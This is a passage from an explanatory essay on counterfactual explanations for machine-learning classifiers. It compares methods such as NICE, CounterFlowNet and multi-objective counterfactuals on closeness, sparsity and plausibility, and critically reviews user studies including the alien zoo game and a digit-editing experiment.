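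The new version retrieves the k most similar pairs instead of only one. For each pair, it tries the values of the second member (Beth, in the example) and of similar real cases in Beth's class. If each pair supplies up to m different sets of values, the program can choose from up to k × m candidates. For example, ten pairs with five sets each would give 50.

Smyth and Keane also made the class check stricter. The original program accepted any change of class, whereas the new one requires the candidate's class to match that of the real case that supplied the values. With two classes, this makes no difference. But suppose a model sorts wines into seven grades, the query is in grade 5, and the stored pair runs from grade 5 to grade 7. If the candidate comes out as grade 4, the new program rejects it, whereas the original would accept it even though values taken from a better wine had produced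 a worse one.

They tested the new version on ten datasets, using a different type of model (a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees) and values of k from 1 to 100. They compared it with two versions of the original method. One copies values only from the stored pair. The other also tries neighbours' values, which makes it the same as the new method with k set to 1.

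Coverage rose above 80 per cent in every dataset once k was large enough. Average coverage was almost twice that of the original method with neighbours' values. The counterfactuals were also closer, at about a third of the average relative distance of the simpler version, which copies only from the stored pair. Values of k between 10 and 20 worked well on all ten datasets, and results were similar when Smyth and Keane allowed three changes instead of two.

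Since coverage nearly doubled in this test, the original method must have done much worse here than the 94 per cent it reached in 2020, probably covering not much more than half of the queries on average. Brughmans and colleagues found a similar figure. The stricter check may explain some of the drop, and so may the number of stored pairs, which Smyth and Keane capped at twice the number of queries. The 94 per cent looks like a favourable result from one set of conditions rather than a typical one.

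Some of the improvement was also bound to happen. The candidates from the nearest pair are still available when the program looks at ten pairs, so adding pairs can never reduce coverage or make the closest counterfactual for a query more distant. The experiment was needed to measure the gains, which are large.

The relative distances are not comparable with those from 2020 because the definition changed. Smyth and Keane now divide the distance from the query to its counterfactual by the distance between the two members of the stored pair that the program used, rather than by an average over the whole dataset. They also report that trying neighbours' values made the original method's counterfactuals more distant on average. They attribute this to the inclusion of queries that would otherwise have had no counterfactual, and so no distance to count. A method can therefore look worse on distance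 because it explains more queries.

The third measure was diversity, the share of a dataset's features that the program ever changes. It was about three times as high as with the original method, but it varied widely between datasets. The counterfactuals for Abalone changed over 80 per cent of the features at least once, while those for a credit dataset never changed more than 25 to 30 per cent of them. Diversity helps an applicant who cannot make the first change suggested, but a high score does not guarantee that any of the alternatives will suit them.

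Smyth and Keane did not compare the new version with methods that generate values from scratch, such as Wachter and colleagues', mainly because those methods cannot guarantee values that occur in real cases. They also left user tests for later and instead used relative distance as a stand-in for plausibility, although their 2021 survey had questioned the link between the two.

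## When the criteria conflict

Smyth and Keane use distance as a stand-in for plausibility, which works only if close counterfactuals also tend to be plausible. Often they are not, partly because of where the model's decision boundary lies. Suppose a lender's refused applicants mostly earn about $30,000, its approved applicants mostly earn about $60,000, and few people earn anything in between. A model trained on these applicants could put its decision boundary anywhere in the gap, say at $45,000. For an applicant who earns $32,000, the nearest counterfactual is then an income of just over $45,000, which hardly any applicants have. An income typical of approved applicants would be more plausible, but it would require a raise of $28,000 instead of $13,000. The conflict is weaker where the classes overlap, because there may then be many real cases near the boundary.

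Sparsity causes trouble when features depend on one another. Let us measure income (u) and savings (v) in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that customers follow a two-dimensional bell curve in which the two have a correlation of 0.9. The density of customers at any point is then proportional to exp(−Q/2), where

Q = (u² − 2 × 0.9uv + v²) / (1 − 0.9²)

An applicant's income and savings are both one standard deviation below average, and the model approves anyone for whom u + v is at least 0. She would be approved if she raised only her income, by two standard deviations, or if she raised both by one. The L1 distance is 2 either way. Raising only her income is sparser, but it gives her a high income and low savings, where Q is 20. Raising both makes her average on both, where Q is 0 and customers are about 22,000 times as common.

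Closeness and sparsity can conflict too, as they did when the drinker could cut two units or make two small adjustments. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) write in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* that it is usually impossible to maximise all the desirable properties at once.

The two EEG recordings from the Dublin group's survey show the conflict in real data. They come from work by Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*. The artificial one was about ten times closer to the query than the real one and also sparser, but it was out-of-distribution. (The survey calls the recordings EEGs, but they may show a heartbeat, since the five datasets in the 2020 paper include heart recordings and no brain recordings.)

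### Three counterfactuals for the clerk

Suppose the lender could offer the clerk, who earns $30,000, any of three counterfactuals. A raises her income to $45,000 and changes nothing else. B raises her income slightly and has her borrow a little less over a slightly shorter term. C raises her income moderately and also gives her more savings, a longer time in her job and a few more years of age, so that she resembles many approved customers. The scores are invented, and lower is better in every column:

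| Counterfactual | Features changed | Scaled L1 distance | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| C | 4 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

One counterfactual dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Here A is the sparsest, B is the closest and C fits the data best, so none dominates another. To pick one, the lender could add up the scores, and the result depends on how much each score counts:

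| Weights | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 6.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | B |
| Features changed count double | 7.4 | 9.3 | 13.2 | A |
| Outlier factor counts five times | 16.0 | 13.5 | 13.2 | C |

Equal weights count one more changed feature as exactly as bad as one more MAD of distance, and nobody has shown that it is. The result also depends on the units. With bell-shaped data, the standard deviation is about 1.5 times the MAD, so a lender that scaled by the standard deviation would get distances of 2.0, 1.0 and 2.8. Equal weights would then favor A (5.4) over B (5.8), although the clerk, the model and the three counterfactuals are unchanged.

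The weights reflect a judgement about what matters in an explanation, and that judgement does not come from the lender's data. Laugel and colleagues observe that researchers usually justify the criteria they choose but rarely justify how they combine them.

### Adding up the scores

Wachter and colleagues' formula is already a weighted sum, although its λ balances only the distance against reaching the target score. Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, include plausibility and sparsity as well. Their program, also called CounterFlowNet, learns to alter a query one feature at a time. It gives each finished counterfactual a reward:

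R = R_v^λv × R_d^λd × R_p^λp × R_s^λs

The four factors measure whether the class changes (v), closeness (d), plausibility (p) and sparsity (s). Each exponent is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the program multiplies the factors, a counterfactual that falls far short of changing the class gets no reward, however good it is otherwise. If the class changes by a clear margin, R_v is 1, and taking logarithms turns the rest into a weighted sum of penalties:

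−log R = λd × distance + λs × (features changed − 1) + λp × (outlier factor − 1)

An outlier factor below 1 adds no penalty. With equal weights, the clerk's three counterfactuals have penalties of 4.4, 4.3 and 7.2. Each is 2 less than its total in the table, so B still has the lowest. But CounterFlowNet does not always return the counterfactual with the lowest penalty. It draws counterfactuals at random and is more likely to draw those with a higher reward, so the clerk could get both A and B, whose penalties are nearly equal.

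Furman and colleagues weighted the criteria differently across tests. For four datasets, they set the weight for sparsity to 0.8 and those for closeness and plausibility to 0.4 each. For a fifth, from the loan platform Lending Club, they lowered sparsity to 0.5 and closeness to 0.3. In a separate set of tests, where they divided every continuous feature into four bands, they switched off closeness and plausibility.

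They also varied the weights on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Raising the plausibility weight improved the outlier scores but made the counterfactuals more distant. Raising the closeness weight made them both sparser and more plausible, probably because the query describes a real person, so counterfactuals near it are often near real data. Closeness and plausibility both count against distant, arbitrary counterfactuals, and conflict mainly in how they rank the nearer ones.

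Using a weighted sum can also rule out a good compromise. Suppose three counterfactuals have scores of (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2.8, 2.8) on two criteria, where lower is better. None dominates another, and many people might prefer the balanced one. But with weights w₁ and w₂, the totals of the two lopsided ones average 2.5(w₁ + w₂), so at least one of them always beats the balanced one's 2.8(w₁ + w₂), and no choice of weights will select the balanced one.

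### Setting limits

A program can turn one criterion into a requirement and optimise the rest, instead of weighing them against each other. Laugel and colleagues give examples of methods that prioritise criteria in this way. FACE restricts the search to regions with plenty of data, then looks for the closest counterfactual there. Growing Spheres deals with distance first and then sparsity.

With a limit, nobody has to say how many changed features are worth one MAD of distance, but someone still has to choose the limit. If the lender allows at most two changes, the clerk gets A. If it instead requires an outlier factor below 2, B and C remain, and she gets B because it is closer. Lowering that limit to 1.5 leaves only C. If the lender applies both the two-change limit and the outlier limit of 2, she gets no explanation at all. Keane and Smyth's two-feature limit had this weakness in Brughmans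 and colleagues' test, where it left a third to a half of queries unexplained.

CounterFlowNet can also enforce limits set by the user, by setting the probability of every forbidden change to zero before each step. Furman and colleagues tested this on the census data. Their strictest rules locked sex, race, native country and marital status, and did not let age or education fall. When they retrained the program under these rules, the average distance rose from 0.22 to 0.33, and the share of continuous features that changed noticeably rose from 41 to 49 per cent. The outlier score barely rose, from 0.22 to 0.24. When they imposed the rules without retraining, the distance was 0.28, but 97 per cent of the counterfactuals changed the class instead of 99 per cent.

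If rules about which features may change forbid the most effective change, the program has to make larger or more numerous changes to other features. The counterfactual is then less close to the original case, less sparse, or both.

### Keeping every undominated option

A program can also leave the judgement until the end and return every counterfactual that no other dominates. Economists and engineers call such a collection a Pareto set. In 2020 Susanne Dandl and colleagues published a method of this kind, called multi-objective counterfactuals. Slides by BigInsight (2021), a Norwegian research centre, list the four quantities that it tries to make small:

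- the distance between the model's prediction and the desired one;
- the distance between the query and the counterfactual;
- the number of changed features;
- the distance between the counterfactual and the nearest real case.

The method searches with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of candidates, repeatedly alters and recombines them, and favours those that few others dominate. It also favours candidates that differ from the rest in their scores and feature values. *counterfactuals: An R Package for Counterfactual Explanation Methods* (2023) explains that the method returns the undominated candidates from all generations and that users can weigh the criteria after seeing the options. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) adds that the resulting set is more diverse.

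The clerk would receive A, B and C together. She would learn that either a large raise alone or three small changes would have been enough, which she could not learn from any single total.

The set of undominated candidates soon becomes too long to read as candidates and criteria are added. If 1,000 candidates had random, unrelated scores, about 7 of them would be undominated on two criteria, 29 on three and 76 on four. Real scores are related, so the actual numbers may be lower or higher. Someone usually still has to pick a few candidates to show, which takes the same judgement as setting weights for the criteria.

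An undominated counterfactual can also be poor if the criteria are incomplete. *P2CE* (2026) compares a new method with MAPOCAM, an older one that guarantees undominated results, on three scores: the average change in the continuous features, the largest such change and the number of changed features. MAPOCAM offered the better set of trade-offs on these scores, but none of them measures plausibility, and MAPOCAM produced outliers. It was also far slower, taking 100 seconds on one dataset where P2CE took less than one.

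### Walking from the query towards a real case

NICE, a program by Brughmans and colleagues, starts with the query and its nearest unlike neighbour, chosen from real cases that the model classifies correctly. It then copies the neighbour's feature values into the query one at a time. At each step, it tries each remaining feature and keeps the copy with the highest reward, stopping as soon as the class changes. This search is greedy because it takes the best next step without checking whether a worse one would lead to a better counterfactual.

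The reward depends on which criterion the user wants to favour:

- For sparsity, it is how far the step moves the model's score towards the other class.
- For closeness, it is the same movement divided by the distance that the step adds.
- For plausibility, it is the same movement multiplied by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

The plausibility reward multiplies two parts that can both be negative, in which case the product is positive. As written, the formula therefore rewards a step that moves the score the wrong way and also makes the case less realistic. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that the error can rise along the way, but found that the reward still works in practice.

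They illustrate the versions with a divorced 52-year-old saleswoman from the census data who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains. The model predicts that she earns less than $50,000. Her nearest unlike neighbour is 54, works 50 hours a week and has capital gains of $5,178. The versions that favour sparsity and closeness copy only the neighbour's capital gains. The one that favours plausibility also copies the age, presumably because people with larger capital gains tend to be older.

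This example also shows that favoring plausibility can add an unnecessary change, in this case to the saleswoman's age. Capital gains alone were enough to change the prediction, and NICE stops when the class changes, so the plausibility version must have copied the age first and found that the prediction stayed the same. The saleswoman might find a 54-year-old investor slightly more believable, but she might also conclude that her age counted against her.

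In their test on 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues ranked these versions of NICE, the unedited neighbour and six other methods from 1 (best) to 10. They also checked how many counterfactuals for one model changed the prediction of a second model that had learned from the same data. These are the results for the neural network:

| Version | Sparsity rank | Closeness rank | Plausibility rank | Also works on the second model |
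|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited neighbour | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 94.3% |
| Favours sparsity | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 68.3% |
| Favours closeness | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 68.7% |
| Favours plausibility | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 81.3% |

The versions that favour sparsity and closeness are nearly interchangeable. Both do much better than the unedited neighbour on those two criteria and worse on plausibility. The version that favours plausibility falls between these two and the neighbour, and is slightly worse than the neighbour even on plausibility. When a random forest replaces the neural network, the plausibility version and the neighbour tie on plausibility, and the other results follow the same pattern.

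Across all ten methods, the ranks for sparsity and closeness correlated at 0.76 to 0.85, depending on the model and the distance measure. Brughmans and colleagues conclude that the main conflict is between these two criteria and plausibility. Failed searches inflate the correlations because they receive the worst rank on every criterion. But NICE always finds a counterfactual, and its versions show the same conflict.

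The last column matters to anyone who acts on an explanation. If the lender replaces its model while the clerk is raising their income, a counterfactual from the closeness version has about a 30% chance of no longer working. Brughmans and colleagues connect this with plausibility, because predictions are less certain where data are thin, so models are more likely to disagree there. A small margin could also explain it, since a counterfactual just over one model's boundary may lie on the wrong side of another's, even where data are plentiful.

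Delaney, Greene and Keane had already used a similar approach for recordings. They argue that a sparse counterfactual for a recording should change one continuous stretch, not scattered moments. Their program, Native Guide, finds the nearest unlike neighbour and the stretch of it that most influenced the network's decision. It copies a short piece of that stretch into the query and lengthens the piece until the class changes. At worst, it copies the whole neighbour. They aim to keep the plausibility of the real recording while changing much less of the query. But as with Keane and Smyth's method for tables, the copied part may not fit the rest.

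### How newer methods score

CounterFlowNet's results show how far the conflict persists in recent methods. Furman and colleagues compared it with three others on five datasets with continuous features. These are the averages for the Lending Club loans, except that the outlier score is a median. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Distance | Categorical features changed | Continuous features changed | Outlier score |
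|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFlowNet | 0.56 | 41% | 29% | 0.21 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.63 | 65% | 94% | 0.15 |
| DiCE | 0.82 | 19% | 79% | 0.03 |
| DiCoFlex | 1.06 | 76% | 94% | 0.05 |

The two closest methods had the two worst outlier scores. On all five datasets, CounterFlowNet was the closest and changed the fewest continuous features, while DiCE had the best outlier score and changed the fewest categorical features. DiCE's outlier scores are expected because the version tested searches the training data for counterfactuals.

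The differences in plausibility are small, though. The outlier score is the logarithm of the local outlier factor, so if the logarithm is natural, scores of 0.21 and 0.03 correspond to factors of about 1.23 and 1.03. Neither suggests an isolated case. A lender might reasonably accept slightly less plausible counterfactuals if they are a third closer. It might care more that 6 per cent of CounterFlowNet's attempts on these loans did not change the class, while the other methods always succeeded.

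Oleksii Furman also led the work on CEL, which compares 14 methods on 18 datasets using the same models, measures and data splits. No method was best on everything. Among the methods that explain single cases, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals and DiCE the sparsest, but both methods' counterfactuals lay in regions with little data. C-CHVAE and PPCEF, which use models of the data's distribution, produced counterfactuals that fitted the data well and almost always changed the class. Average running times ranged from under a second for Wachter and colleagues' method to more than 470 seconds for Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method.

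DiCE did well on plausibility in one comparison and less well in the other. The two comparisons used different measures, and probably different versions of the program, since DiCE can search in several ways. We may therefore be unable to tell from a method's name alone how it balances the conflicting criteria.

The results for Keane and Smyth's method, which CEL includes under the name SACE, are more puzzling. It fits the data best in CEL but came last on plausibility in Brughmans and colleagues' test. Its counterfactuals in CEL are also much more distant than those of other methods, and they are not among the sparsest. This is strange for a method that is limited to changing two features, particularly as one of the datasets has 64. CEL's version may not enforce the limit. If so, CEL's results are for a method that gives up sparsity for plausibility, whereas Keane and Smyth designed theirs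 to keep both.

### One change for several people

So far, each counterfactual has had to suit only one query. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Guéret and colleagues (2023) add the aim that similar cases should share an explanation. The idea came from focus groups with dairy farmers testing disease-prediction models. A farmer might see five cows with similar blood-cell counts and a model that predicts all five will fall ill. Five different target counts would be hard to remember, but a single target for all five might reveal a pattern in the herd.

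Sharing a target usually reduces closeness. Suppose a model would put three people in the higher income class if they worked at least 41, 45 and 50 hours a week respectively. A shared target has to be at least 50, the highest of the three, so two of them see a larger change than they need.

Warren and colleagues' program starts with a group made up of a query and similar cases in the same class. It first generates an ordinary counterfactual for each case and finds which features change most often. It then takes values for those features from real cases in the other class, copies each set of values into every member of the group, and keeps the set that changes the class for the most members. Even that set may not change the class for every member, so a shared explanation can also reduce coverage.

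They tested the idea on 207 people, who learned to predict how an AI system classified incomes from the census data. One group saw a separate counterfactual for each person. For example, Tom would have earned over $50,000 if he had worked 50 hours a week, Mary if she had worked 62 and Joe if he had worked 45. Another group saw the same target, 50 hours, for all three. A third group also saw a hint that the person belonged to a set of similar people. The shared counterfactuals brought "modest but definite" improvements in people's understanding of the system.

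The experiment did not show that sharing is worth the loss of closeness, because the separate counterfactuals were not the closest ones available. The researchers had deliberately made them diverse. If 50 hours is enough for Mary, her separate target of 62 was 12 hours too high, and the shared explanation was closer to her real situation. Participants may have learned more from the shared counterfactuals because a constant target is easier to remember than a varying one. Separate counterfactuals that were each just over the boundary might have done better.

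## Experiments that set closeness against plausibility

A computed score can measure how much closeness a program gives up for a better fit with the data, but not which of the two helps the reader of the explanation more. Two studies from 2022 examined this with people, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, people did better at a game when they saw the closest counterfactuals than when they saw real cases from the training data. In the second, people created their own counterfactuals, and they made large changes that produced fairly typical members of the new class.

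### Feeding aliens

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, asked people to run an imaginary zoo for aliens. Players chose a diet from five plants, with up to six leaves of each, without being told which plants were nutritious. They started with ten aliens and fed them 12 times. Each time, the pack grew or shrank at a rate that a model predicted from the diet. After every second feeding, players saw their last two diets alongside counterfactual diets that would have given better results.

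Under the rule that the model learned, more leaves of plant 2 make the pack grow faster, but only if the diet also contains either one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 make no difference.

One group saw the closest counterfactual diets, which the program found with a method much like Wachter and colleagues'. The other group saw the closest ones that occurred in the training data. Kuhl and colleagues called these "computationally plausible" and expected them to work better, because repeatedly seeing real cases might give players a more accurate picture of the data.

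They recruited 100 people and assigned them to the groups at random. They excluded 26, mostly for careless play or answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the training-data group.

The result was the opposite of what they expected. The closest group's packs grew larger, and the gap widened as the game went on (p = .017 for the interaction between group and round). The gap was significant only in the last two rounds, at 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Over the whole game, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .112).

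A survey after the game showed no significant differences between the groups either:

| Survey measure | Closest | Training data | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements about which plants were relevant (out of 5) | 2.85 | 3.21 | .255 |
| Correct judgements about which were irrelevant (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.18 | .643 |
| Feedback helped to increase the pack (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.64 | .968 |
| Feedback was usable (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.61 | .513 |
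| Feedback would help others (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.65 | .631 |

Someone guessing at random would get 2.5 plants right. On the relevant plants, only the training-data group did significantly better than that, even though its packs were smaller. But the direct comparison gives no good evidence that the groups differed in how well they understood the rule.

Delaney and colleagues, who ran the study of edited images, later described this experiment as finding no evidence that people could distinguish the two kinds of counterfactual. This is right about the ratings but leaves out the difference in performance. The omission matters because they go on to say that the few existing comparisons perhaps give less support to minimal changes than to methods that stay within the data, and the alien game, which is one of those comparisons, favours minimal changes. They also describe one kind of counterfactual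 as using density computations, whereas Kuhl and colleagues mention that approach but restricted those counterfactuals to training cases instead.

### What the packs measured

Pack size is an imperfect measure of learning because small differences in growth rate between diets compound. If one player's pack grows by 20 per cent at every feeding and another's by 10 per cent, they have about 30 and 18 aliens after six feedings, and about 89 and 31 after 12. The gap widens even if neither player learns anything. The closest group's late lead may therefore come from slightly better choices much earlier. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, acknowledge that the game may favour players who find a good diet early.

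Each counterfactual is a better diet, so players could also improve by copying it at the next feeding, without knowing why it works. This would fit the closest group's weak performance at naming the relevant plants. It's less clear why copying would help one group more than the other, unless small corrections are easier to remember.

The exclusions are another reason for caution. Kuhl and colleagues excluded 10 of the 50 people in the closest group but 16 of the 50 in the training-data group. Nearly half of those 26 people had given uniformly positive or negative answers in the survey after the game. If the type of counterfactual affected how people answered, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. The imbalance could easily be chance, but Kuhl and colleagues say the result needs confirmation in larger studies.

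Their 2023 study used the same game with 161 recruits, but tested only counterfactuals that made minimal changes. One group saw how each diet could have been better, a second saw how it could have been worse, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no counterfactuals. Players who saw better diets did better than the fourth group from round four onwards, while those who saw only worse diets did no better than the fourth group. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, the 2022 paper that introduced the game, had also found that counterfactuals helped. We therefore have good evidence that close counterfactuals help people in this game, at least when they show improvements. But neither study included counterfactuals from the training data, so we don't know whether those help compared with no explanation.

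The 2023 study also casts doubt on the survey. Players who saw no counterfactuals rated their feedback about as highly (0.760) as those who saw the most useful kind (0.756). The players who saw none also scored highest on identifying the plants, probably because Kuhl and colleagues left out anyone who answered "I do not know". If these measures can't show whether players had a helpful explanation at all, they could easily miss a difference between two kinds of counterfactual.

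### A world with nothing to know

Kuhl and colleagues explain the 2022 result partly by the strangeness of the setting. On Connell and Keane's account, a scenario is plausible if it fits what people already know. Players knew nothing about feeding aliens, so they had no reason to find a diet from the training data more believable than any other. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest diets may have seemed more plausible because they were more similar to what the player had just done. Stanley and colleagues' work on memories makes this reasonable, but the survey did not ask how plausible the diets seemed. Kuhl and colleagues also suggest that a near miss motivates people to improve, and that larger differences are harder to take in.

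The way they built the data made the test even less favourable to plausibility. They started with a dataset that contained every combination of plants equally often, then trained the model on a sample that could include at most a third of those combinations, so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. If they sampled at random, any diet missing from the training data was missing by chance, whereas a combination may be missing among real loan applicants because it is impossible, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years' service. In the alien world, restricting counterfactuals to the training data made them more distant without making them more realistic, so the experiment could show the drawbacks of the restriction but hardly any of its benefits.

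The restriction probably also made the counterfactuals less sparse. Suppose a player enters the first diet below and the second is missing from the training data (the figures are invented):

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Plant 4 | Plant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's diet | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Closest counterfactual | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Closest in the training data | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

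The closest counterfactual shows that the third leaf of plant 4 was one too many. The training case makes the same correction but also adds a leaf of plant 3, which has no effect, so the player cannot tell which change mattered. The closest group may therefore have performed better because its counterfactuals contained fewer unnecessary changes. To separate this effect from the effect of closeness, an experimenter would have to hold the number of changed plants constant.

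### Repairing images

Delaney and colleagues had people make their own counterfactuals, rather than judge or learn from existing ones, and compared them with counterfactuals from four algorithms. The researchers trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. Both were right at least about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers randomly chose 50 digits and 30 doodles from the images that the networks got wrong.

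Participants used a simple drawing tool to add to each image or erase parts of it. The instructions told them, for example, that an image showed a 5 that the program had labelled as a 3, and asked them to edit it "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5". Forty-two people edited the digits, and half of them were told to make the smallest possible changes. Five people edited the doodles, in what the researchers call a pilot. All were computer science students.

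The four algorithms were Min-Edit (a version of Wachter and colleagues' method), Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, CEM-PN and Revise. CEM-PN makes a small number of changes and uses an autoencoder to keep the result close to the data. Revise changes a compressed version of the image and then generates a new image from it, so the result can look quite different from the original.

On the digits, people made larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and the prototype method, by both L1 and L2 distance (p < .001). Revise made larger changes than people by L1 and similar ones by L2. Telling people to change as little as possible made their edits smaller, but these were still larger than those of the three conservative algorithms.

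Delaney and colleagues also scored how well each edited image represented its intended class. Besides IM1 and an outlier score, they measured the network's confidence by running it repeatedly with some of its neurons switched off at random. A good counterfactual should get a high average confidence that varies little between runs. Finally, they used each set of 50 edited digits to train a simple classifier and tested it on 10,000 other digits. The last column of the table gives its accuracy as a percentage of what the same classifier achieved with 50 prototypes:

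| Source | Confidence (higher is better) | Variation (lower is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | Outlier score (higher is better) | Value as training data (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.7% |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.2% |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.3% |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.8% |
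| People | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50.1% |

People have the best result in every column except the outlier score, where Revise is far ahead and the prototype method is slightly ahead. But the IM1 scores are nearly identical, and people's digits are less than one percentage point better than the prototype method's as training data. The clearest difference is in confidence, partly because minimal methods stop near the decision boundary, where the network is unsure by definition.

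Revise's results show that a large change isn't enough to make a counterfactual resemble a human one. Its edits to the digits were about as large as people's, but the network's confidence was lower for them than for any others. On the doodles, Revise often failed to produce a counterfactual. When it succeeded, it did better than people on the outlier score (0.12 against 0.05), IM1 (0.99 against 1.02) and variation (0.03 against 0.15), but the network's confidence was again much higher for people's edits (0.71, against 0.16 for Revise's).

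The last test compared the counterfactuals with prototypes of the intended class. Two images counted as similar if the same small adjustment to the network would affect its errors on both similarly. By this measure, people's counterfactuals were closer to the prototypes than any algorithm's, for both digits and doodles. Some of the edits show why. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms made barely visible changes to a few pixels. People also completed a half-drawn pizza, apparently using their knowledge of what pizzas look like.

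Delaney and colleagues conclude that people explain by making larger, meaningful edits rather than minimal ones, and that prototypes guide these edits. The results support this as a description of what these participants drew, but whether it also describes how people explain decisions depends on the task.

### Was this explaining?

In this task, the image already belongs to the counterfactual class. The participant sees a badly drawn 5 and turns it into a better 5, which makes it more typical. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, isn't usually an obvious approval whom the bank misread. A task closer to the loan case would be to show people a 5 that the network labelled correctly and ask what would have made it a 3. They might then change only the stroke that distinguishes the two digits.

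The instructions also gave people a reason to change the digit more than necessary. Anyone trying to help a program recognise a 5 should make it as clear as possible, whereas explaining the mistake might require only the missing detail. Delaney and colleagues seem to have recognised that purpose matters, since the journal version of their paper adds an analysis of "explanation goals" to account for the difference between people and machines.

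Participants' larger edits may partly reflect the editing tool and the lack of feedback, which made the smallest change hard to find even for people who wanted to make it. An algorithm can run the network after each adjustment and stop when the label changes. The editing program let participants draw, erase and start again, but its description doesn't mention any way for them to know when they had changed enough, so it made sense to overshoot. The cursor also worked as a pen or an eraser, so participants probably couldn't make faint changes to many pixels, as an algorithm can.

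### Averaging people's edits

Each algorithm also produced one counterfactual per image, while up to 42 people edited each image. Delaney and colleagues therefore averaged the human versions of each image, pixel by pixel, and scored the result. An average can be more typical than any of the images that went into it, just as an average of many faces looks more regular than most faces.

The effect follows from a simple identity. Let xᵢ be one person's edited image, x̄ the average of all of them, and p any fixed image:

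‖x̄ − p‖² = average of ‖xᵢ − p‖² − average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

The last term measures how much people's edits differ from one another, and it can't be negative. So the squared distance from the average image to p is never greater than the average squared distance from the individual edits to p, and it is smaller whenever the edits differ.

Averaging affects the study's two main findings differently. If p is the original image, averaging makes people's changes look smaller than they were, so the finding that people make large changes still stands. But if p is a prototype, averaging makes people's edits look more typical. The test of similarity to prototypes used the network's responses instead of pixel distances, so the identity does not apply exactly, but averaging could well have a similar effect.

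It would be fairer to score each person's image separately and then average the scores. Delaney and colleagues have published their participants' data, so other researchers could check how much difference this makes. I would be surprised if it removed the rotor blades, but it might reduce people's lead on the closer measures.

### Making, liking and learning

Delaney and colleagues write that people "prefer" counterfactuals that rely on prototypes. But their participants never chose between two explanations, and nobody had to learn from the edited images. The explanations people produce may differ from the ones they would like to receive, and both may differ from the ones that would teach them most. For example, a teacher who writes out a perfect 5 may not show a pupil what was wrong with the pupil's own.

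The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the alien game measured something closer to learning. Plausibility also had a different meaning in each. In the game, a diet was plausible if it occurred in the training data, while in the image study a good counterfactual resembled typical members of its class. A training case can lie right next to the decision boundary and be quite untypical, and in the alien data no combination of plants was more common than another. Neither study tested whether people learn more from a typical counterfactual than from a close one.

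The type of data probably also matters, since small changes are easy to see in a diet but not always in an image. Delaney's doctoral thesis, *Post-Hoc, Contrastive, Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Time Series and Image Data* (2024), likewise concludes that the properties of good explanations do not readily carry over from tables to images.

Prior knowledge might also reconcile the results, since people know what a 5 looks like but not what aliens eat. If it were the main reason, people should favour plausible counterfactuals over close ones in any familiar domain. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about this in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*. They showed people pairs of counterfactuals and asked which was more satisfying. The counterfactuals came from DiCE, which aimed for small changes; FACE, which returned cases from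 the data; and their own method, which was a compromise between the two.

Preferences varied with the topic. For German credit applications, participants didn't significantly prefer any method in 430 choices. For the US census data, they slightly preferred FACE to DiCE in 573 choices, but not significantly (p = .084). For a synthetic dataset about lung cancer, they preferred DiCE, which makes small changes, to FACE (p = .014), even though people know something about smoking and cancer and some participants mentioned this knowledge in their comments. Prior knowledge alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

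That one significant result is weak evidence. There were nine comparisons, from three pairs of methods on three datasets, and if people had no real preferences, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be about 37 per cent, assuming the tests were independent. In the credit study, participants explained 28 choices by saying that more detail was better, and only two by saying that they preferred fewer changes. In the census study, at least 40 comments favoured more information or similar qualities, and eight favoured fewer changes. Some people rejected an explanation because its changes seemed too small to produce the result. Williams and colleagues think people may see a longer list of changes as a more detailed plan of action.

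When people imagine having to make the changes themselves, they may prefer smaller ones. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 people to choose between two ways a rejected loan application could succeed. Participants chose the closer one about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers had already removed implausible suggestions, such as those that lowered an applicant's income, so the study did not test closeness against plausibility. The result suggests that closeness has some appeal when the options are all reasonable, but participants' comments show that they disagreed about which changes were hard to make.

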